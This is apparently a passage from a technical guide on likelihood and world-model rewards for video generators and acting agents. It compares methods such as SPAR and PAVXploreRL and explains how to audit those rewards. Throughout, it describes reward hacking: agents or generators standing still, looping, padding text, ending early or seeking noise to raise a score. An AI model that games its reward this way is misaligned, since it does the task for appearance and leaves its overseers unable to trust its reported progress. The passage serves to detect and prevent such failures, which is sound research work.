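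With text prompts, the share of MAGI-1's videos that an automatic judge found physically consistent rose from 25.0% to 33.1%, but the share that followed the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that fewer videos followed the prompt because the reward doesn't depend on the text. Another possible reason is that a video is easier to predict if it leaves out a difficult event. The method often failed on sudden events, such as a match bursting a balloon. In a smaller study with human judges, however, agreement with the prompt hardly changed.

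Selection also optimizes a score much less strongly than training does. Choosing the best of 16 videos can make any particular video at most 16 times as likely to appear, so if the generator almost never produces frozen videos, the selected ones will rarely be frozen either. Training an agent on the same score puts no such limit on how much more likely an outcome can become.

### Each video's own frozen frames

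A high WMReward may mean that the motion is plausible or only that the scene is easy to predict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, separate the two by giving each video its own reference. They take its first and middle frames, repeat each to make two motionless clips, and run the same V-JEPA 2 model on those. The basic reward is

B = average prediction error on the frozen clips − average prediction error on the video

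If plain scenery lowers both errors equally, the difference between them doesn't change. The reference has to come from the video itself, because a reference shared by all candidates would add the same number to every score and not change their ranking.

The full method also gives more weight to the parts of the image with the largest errors, reduces the penalty for brief peaks in error, and compares predictions made with longer and shorter histories. In the main tests, each rule chose from the same three videos for each of 538 inputs. Physics-IQ Verified is a revised version of Physics-IQ, and the other two benchmarks use text prompts. The last column shows the percentage of videos that a language model, GPT-6 Sol, judged both faithful to the prompt and physically sensible.

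| Selection rule | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.59 | 62.08 | 59.81 |
| WMReward | 42.88 | 61.88 | 61.11 |
| Basic SPAR | 43.49 | 64.17 | 60.56 |
| Full SPAR without frozen clips | 43.85 | 62.08 | 61.11 |
| Full SPAR with another candidate's frozen clips | 42.97 | 61.98 | 61.94 |
| Full SPAR | 44.47 | 65.00 | 62.78 |

Adding the subtraction to WMReward gives basic SPAR, which scores 0.61 and 2.29 points higher on the first two benchmarks and 0.55 lower on the third, a difference of one video in 180. Removing it from full SPAR lowers the scores by 0.62, 2.92 and 1.67 points. When Zhang and colleagues retuned the remaining settings, the version without frozen clips recovered part of the loss, reaching 43.94, 62.50 and 62.22. The subtraction therefore seems to help, most clearly on PhyGenBench, but the gains are small. Human raters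 gave SPAR's selections an average of 4.08 out of 5 for physical plausibility and WMReward's 4.00.

Swapping the frozen clips between candidates removed the benefit on the first two benchmarks, which supports the view that the reference must match the content. But a rule using only the frozen clips also scored 62.78 on VideoPhy-2 Hard. This rule largely favours videos whose still frames are hard to predict. Training a generator on the SPAR reward could therefore make its stills harder to predict without improving its motion.

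### When motion beats a frozen video

A video that is frozen throughout is identical to its own frozen clips, so the two errors are equal and its basic SPAR score is zero, whatever the scene. A moving video scores above zero only if the model predicts its motion better than it predicts stillness in the same scene. The errors in this table are invented.

| Video | Error on the video | Error on its frozen frames | Score without subtraction | Basic SPAR score |
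|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen blank wall | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Cup crumpling under a weight | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| Ball rolling steadily | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.24 | +0.04 |

The subtraction cuts the blank wall's lead over the cup from 0.20 to 0.02, but the wall still wins. Only the ball beats it.

Which case is more common depends on the model. Natural videos seldom stay perfectly still, so V-JEPA 2 might predict movement and therefore predict repeated frames poorly. It might instead have learned that a still scene usually stays still, in which case most moving videos would score below zero. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often moving videos score above zero. They show an example in which WMReward selected a nearly static video of a statue that was supposed to rotate, and SPAR selected one in which it turned.

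In the full formula, a frozen video still scores zero, because each refinement either affects both sides equally or is zero. Two of the refinements give moving videos a small advantage. The adjustment for brief peaks in error is never negative, and the comparison of histories adds about 0.009 to the average candidate, based on the averages Zhang and colleagues report. These additions make it easier for a moving video to score above zero but don't guarantee it.

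### What would happen if the robot did nothing

*PAVXploreRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a video generator to show what a robot's camera will see if the robot carries out a given series of movements. The reference is a prediction from a version of V-JEPA 2, which takes the first frame and the planned movements and predicts a description of the frames to come. Part of the reward depends on this prediction, and it is higher the closer the generated video is to it.

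Wang and colleagues found that this reward tended to favour static videos of high visual quality. They therefore made a second prediction, in which the robot does nothing, and rewarded the generator for being far from it:

reward = −(distance from the prediction with the actions) + λ × (distance from the prediction with no action)

To choose λ, they compared 12 versions of each recording, including the real video, noisy and slowed copies, and the first frame repeated throughout. The real video never received the highest reward when λ was 0. It did in 11% of cases at 0.2, 39% at 0.4 and 82% at 0.8, but only 67% at 1.0.

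The drop at 1.0 may be a mild form of the noise-room problem, as these invented distances suggest.

| Video | Distance, with actions | Distance, no action | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.8 | Reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Frozen | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Noise | 2.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

Noise is far from both predictions. At full weight the two distances cancel, so noise scores higher than the frozen video and nearly as high as the real one. At full weight the reward also gives no guidance when the robot is meant to stay still, because the two predictions are then the same. With a weight of 0.8, a fifth of the original reward remains in that case.

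Leaving out the no-action term during training made the generator only slightly worse by most measures. That is partly because Wang and colleagues used the prediction-based reward for only about a tenth of the training examples and compared the rest with real video.

An engineer could give an acting agent a similar reference by subtracting the log-likelihood of the observed frame under a model of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In the three-room example, that model would predict darkness in the dark room and the usual random pictures in the noise room, so both would earn about zero. Work would still earn a positive reward, because the frames at the bench depend on what the agent does. The agent would also earn a positive reward for balancing a pole, which falls if the agent does nothing. But it would earn nothing while waiting as part of a task, such as letting glue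 dry, even if the experts waited too.

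## Testing a likelihood reward before and during training

Every reference and every bonus fails on some tasks, so an engineer has to check whether a particular reward favours the intended behaviour. The engineer can do much of this without a training run, because a frozen model can score any clip or text. They can compare the scores for expert behaviour with those for degenerate states that an agent might find.

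### Scoring bad behaviour first

Escontrela and colleagues ran this kind of check on VIPER, comparing expert episodes with episodes of random actions, averaged over 40 trajectories. The video model gave the expert higher rewards once the two became distinguishable, and episodes with more task reward also earned more likelihood reward. Expert videos also scored higher than random ones for a robot arm doing a task that only another arm had demonstrated.

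This check has the same weakness as the one for Diffusion Reward. An arm that takes random actions keeps moving, so a model that scores a motionless arm above both the expert and the random arm would still pass. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists blank images, blurry frames and motionless clips among the results of over-optimizing visual rewards, so a test set should include such inputs.

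| Test input | How to make it | What the agent may do if it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen frame | Repeat the first, middle or last frame of an expert clip | Stop moving |
| Held frames | Show each frame two or four times | Move as little as possible |
| Blank frame | Fill the image with one colour | Face a wall or cover the camera |
| Looped segment | Repeat one second of an expert clip | Repeat one movement |
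| Noise clip | Use random pixels or film of a screen showing static | Seek out noise |
| Empty answer | End the text immediately | Write nothing |
| Looped phrase | Repeat a sentence up to the length of a good answer | Loop |

The engineer should score these clips with the complete reward, including any reference model, because a noise clip with a very low log-likelihood can still score well under a likelihood ratio. Some scenes are easier to predict than others, so the engineer should compare each altered clip with its own original, then average the differences and count how often the altered clip scores higher.

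The engineer knows which version in each of these pairs is worse, so no one has to label them. *IsoVRBench* (2026) uses this approach to test video reward models on one property at a time. It finds that current models respond to what the frames contain but not to their order. None of five existing benchmarks reveals this failure.

The test set should also include mild versions. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) tests reward models on subtle and extreme versions of clips with held frames. A score for motion quality agreed with the majority of human raters in only 20% of the subtle cases and 10% of the extreme ones. A model with a separate input for changes between frames agreed with them in 90% of the subtle cases and 93% of the extreme ones.

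The set also needs good behaviour that looks bad, such as an expert waiting for glue to dry. Otherwise a reward that penalises all stillness would get a perfect score. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) tests for both errors with 80 difficult clips, alongside 100 ordinary ones. In 60 of the difficult clips, the robot fails or the outcome isn't visible, and the test counts how many earn a reward. In the other 20, the robot makes progress, and the test counts how many earn nothing.

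A repeated frame only approximates what a robot sees when standing still, because a real camera adds noise and real lights flicker. If a simulator or robot is available, the engineer can also run a few scripted policies for a full episode each: doing nothing, repeating one action, facing the nearest wall, and ending the episode as soon as possible. Their total rewards include any reward lost while getting into each state.

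### An audit of prediction error

It is hard to guess how a model will score stillness. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested whether a video model's prediction error measures how physically surprising an event is. Several of the tests used V-JEPA 2, the model behind WMReward and SPAR.

One test used 192 simulated videos of objects interacting, cut into 5,177 windows of 16 frames. For each window, the model predicted a description of the last four frames. The test measured the model's error on the original window and on three frozen versions, each repeating the window's first, middle or last frame throughout.

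The frozen versions had higher errors on average. In the average video, 84% of windows had an error no higher than the mean error of their frozen versions, ranging from 76% to 89% across three kinds of scene. A reward for low error would therefore have favoured movement in most of these windows. VIPER's model, by contrast, gave high likelihoods to a motionless robot arm. The result suggests that most such videos would score higher than a frozen one under Zhang and colleagues' basic SPAR reward, which makes a similar comparison.

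However, this result may not hold for an acting agent. The software encodes all 16 frames before the model predicts, so information about the last four can leak into the prediction. Hristov and colleagues also note that repeating a frame changes both the content and the history, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of motion.

In an earlier pilot on ten videos, the error tended to rise with the amount of movement across 273 segments (correlation 0.60), but six of the videos contained a nearly motionless segment with a high error. In these segments, colour values changed by less than 0.01 per frame on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the error was lower than when the first frame was repeated. Hristov and colleagues chose the cut-offs to diagnose the problem, so six in ten is not an estimate of how common such segments are.

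In the frozen-frame test, freezing a window usually made it harder to predict, but the correlation showed that naturally quiet windows were, on average, easier to predict than busy ones. An agent that can move can choose between situations, so a reward for low error might still lead it to quiet ones. An engineer therefore needs to test the reward on recordings of naturally quiet scenes as well as on repeated frames.

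Colour and brightness also affected the error. Darkening a whole clip by a fifth lowered the error by 0.0027, about a tenth of the average difference between frozen and original windows. An agent could therefore slightly raise this kind of reward by dimming the lights.

Another test shows that averaging over tasks can hide a bias. A simulated ball fell towards a platform that was either solid or had a gap, then either stopped or kept falling. Stopping produced the higher error in both cases, although it is physically possible only on the solid platform. Impossible events therefore had a lower error than possible ones on the solid platform and a higher error over the gap, and the two differences nearly cancel when averaged. An average could also hide a reward's preference for stillness on half of its tasks, so the engineer should report each task separately.

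### When standing still starts to pay

A frozen clip can score low at first and high later. To measure both scores, the engineer can take an expert clip, repeat one frame from some point onwards, and record the surprisal of every step. Once the model's context contains only copies of that frame, the input and the score stop changing.

The scores in this example are invented. The model uses four frames of context, and a step of expert work has a surprisal of 42 nats. The arm stops in the middle of a movement.

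| Steps since stopping | Surprisal, working arm | Surprisal, motionless arm | Motionless arm's lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 95 | −53 |
| 2 | 42 | 70 | −81 |
| 3 | 42 | 50 | −89 |
| 4 | 42 | 30 | −77 |
| 10 | 42 | 30 | −5 |
| 11 | 42 | 30 | +7 |
| 200 | 42 | 30 | +2,275 |

Stopping loses 89 nats over three steps and then gains 12 nats a step. It breaks even after 3 + 89/12, or 10.4, steps, so the motionless arm is ahead from the eleventh step. In a 200-step episode, stopping would be the worse choice only if the initial loss exceeded 2,364 nats. Discounting also does little to discourage stopping. With a factor of 0.99 per step and no time limit, the later gains still total about 1,164 nats.

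By the same figures, a bonus must give the working arm an average of at least 11.4 nats a step more than the motionless one over 200 steps.

An arm that begins each episode at rest may lose no reward by entering a static state, so the engineer should repeat the measurement from the first frame, the quietest moment of the expert clip and the finished task. The shortest break-even time matters more than the average because training tends to find the most rewarding case. An engineer who refits the model to new recordings has to measure all these scores again.

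For text, the engineer can add copies of a phrase one at a time and compare the total reward with that of ordinary prose of the same length. In the earlier example of a ten-token sentence, the repeated text earns a higher total reward than the prose from the second copy onwards.

### Measures that the reward doesn't contain

During training, a rising reward can mean that the agent is improving or that it has stopped moving. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator on a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 steps the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of movement fell from 68.06 to 27.78. Image quality fell only from 67.91 to 64.23, so an engineer tracking only quality could easily have missed the change. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* reports experiments in which movement fell by 55% and 61% while a measure of how well the video matched the text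 improved.

*CoRe* also compares the reward model's scores for generated and real videos, which were 0.753 and 0.554 by step 500. This comparison is useful for a likelihood reward too, because the most probable sequences score higher than typical expert ones. If the agent scores far above held-out expert episodes, it has probably found something other than expert behaviour.

The simplest measure of movement is the average change in colour values between frames. Hristov and colleagues also recorded the share of pixels that changed by more than 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, a measure that ignores very faint noise. Both measures count a flickering lamp or a shaking camera as movement.

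Savov, Ailuro and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum*, instead measure how much objects move. Their models predict what fixed cameras in a simulated street will record. A segmentation model marks the area covered by each category of moving object, such as vehicles or pedestrians, in frames half a second apart. For each category, the researchers divide the area that the two frames share by the area covered in either frame. The average of these ratios is the clip's staticness, which is 1 if nothing moves.

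The outlines jitter slightly, so even a frozen video scores just below 1 (0.993 in one test). A model could match the average staticness of real video by freezing the busy clips and animating the quiet ones, so Savov and colleagues also report how far each clip's staticness is from that of the real video. On this measure the frozen video was off by 0.565 and their best model by 0.204. The frozen video beat every model on two standard measures of image similarity because most of a street scene doesn't move, so those measures would be a poor check on a reward suspected of favouring stillness.

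Staticness has other limits for someone training an agent, since it assumes a fixed camera and covers only the categories on its list. The score depends on an object's size. An object that shifts sideways by 10 pixels scores 0.6 if it is 40 pixels wide and zero if it is 10 pixels wide. An arm that waves back and forth counts as moving even though its motion is repetitive, so the engineer also needs a measure of variety, such as how much the frames differ across a whole episode and between episodes.

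For text, Chen and Wang count a loop when a span of at least four tokens occurs at least five times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens. This rule found 233 loops in 1,780 texts. A looser rule, with three repeats and 30 tokens, found 309, and a stricter one, with ten repeats and 150 tokens, found 169. Because the count depends on the rule, the engineer should choose one before training and keep it. The share of tokens inside loops is also worth recording, because it can differ from the share of texts that contain a loop. In one model, 34% of texts on lists and data files contained a loop, but loops made up 44% of all the tokens it wrote. These rules catch only exact repeats, so they miss a list in which the same item returns under a new number.

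These measures, together with length and task success, help distinguish the faults. The engineer should record the likelihood, the bonus and any reference score separately, because their sum can hide which one is rising.

| Likely fault | What rises | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| Stillness | Likelihood per step | Movement, variety, task success |
| Looping | Likelihood per step, repeated sequences | Variety and task success, while movement may look normal |
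| Early ending | Total reward | Length and task success, while reward per step may not change |
| Padding | Length, average likelihood per token | Share of the text that answers the question |
| Noise seeking | Bonus or likelihood ratio, movement, variety | Likelihood, task success |

Only measuring task success shows directly whether something is wrong. An agent can also move less because it is improving, as when it learns to balance a pole, so the engineer should compare its movement with the expert's on the same task. A small set of episodes labelled for success will reveal large failures but not small ones. With 50 episodes and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points could easily be chance.

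Labeling the kind of failure also helps. *CriticHack* (2026) counts outcomes while robot policies train on a visual reward. In three control runs on a stacking task, the robot stacked the wrong object in 47, 88 and 91 of 128 trials. A success rate alone would not have shown that the robot stacked competently but picked the wrong object, and a measure of movement would probably have looked normal.

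### Withdrawing the bonus

The last step is to keep training a well-behaved policy while withdrawing its exploration bonus, as suggested earlier for VIPER. The engineer can save the policy and lower the bonus's weight in stages, for example from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and zero. A second copy should continue training with the weight unchanged, to show how much the behaviour drifts without the change. The engineer should also record the bonus's actual size, since a novelty bonus may already have faded before its weight is lowered.

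There is little published evidence on this step, because the VIPER agents that lacked a bonus had trained without one from the start.

If the agent gradually stops moving as the weight falls, the likelihood term probably favours stillness. If it keeps working, the reward may favour work, or the agent may never have stood still long enough to discover that a long pause raises the total. In the invented example, any pause of ten steps or fewer lowers the total, so an agent that tries only short pauses will learn to avoid them.

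Starting some training episodes in the degenerate state helps to separate these explanations. In those episodes, the arm is already motionless and the model's context already contains identical frames, so the agent receives the high reward immediately. If it still learns to leave that state and resume the task with no bonus, the reward probably favours the task. The engineer can also compare the trained policy's total reward with that of the script that does nothing. If the script scores higher, the agent is still doing the task only because training hasn't found that doing nothing earns more reward.
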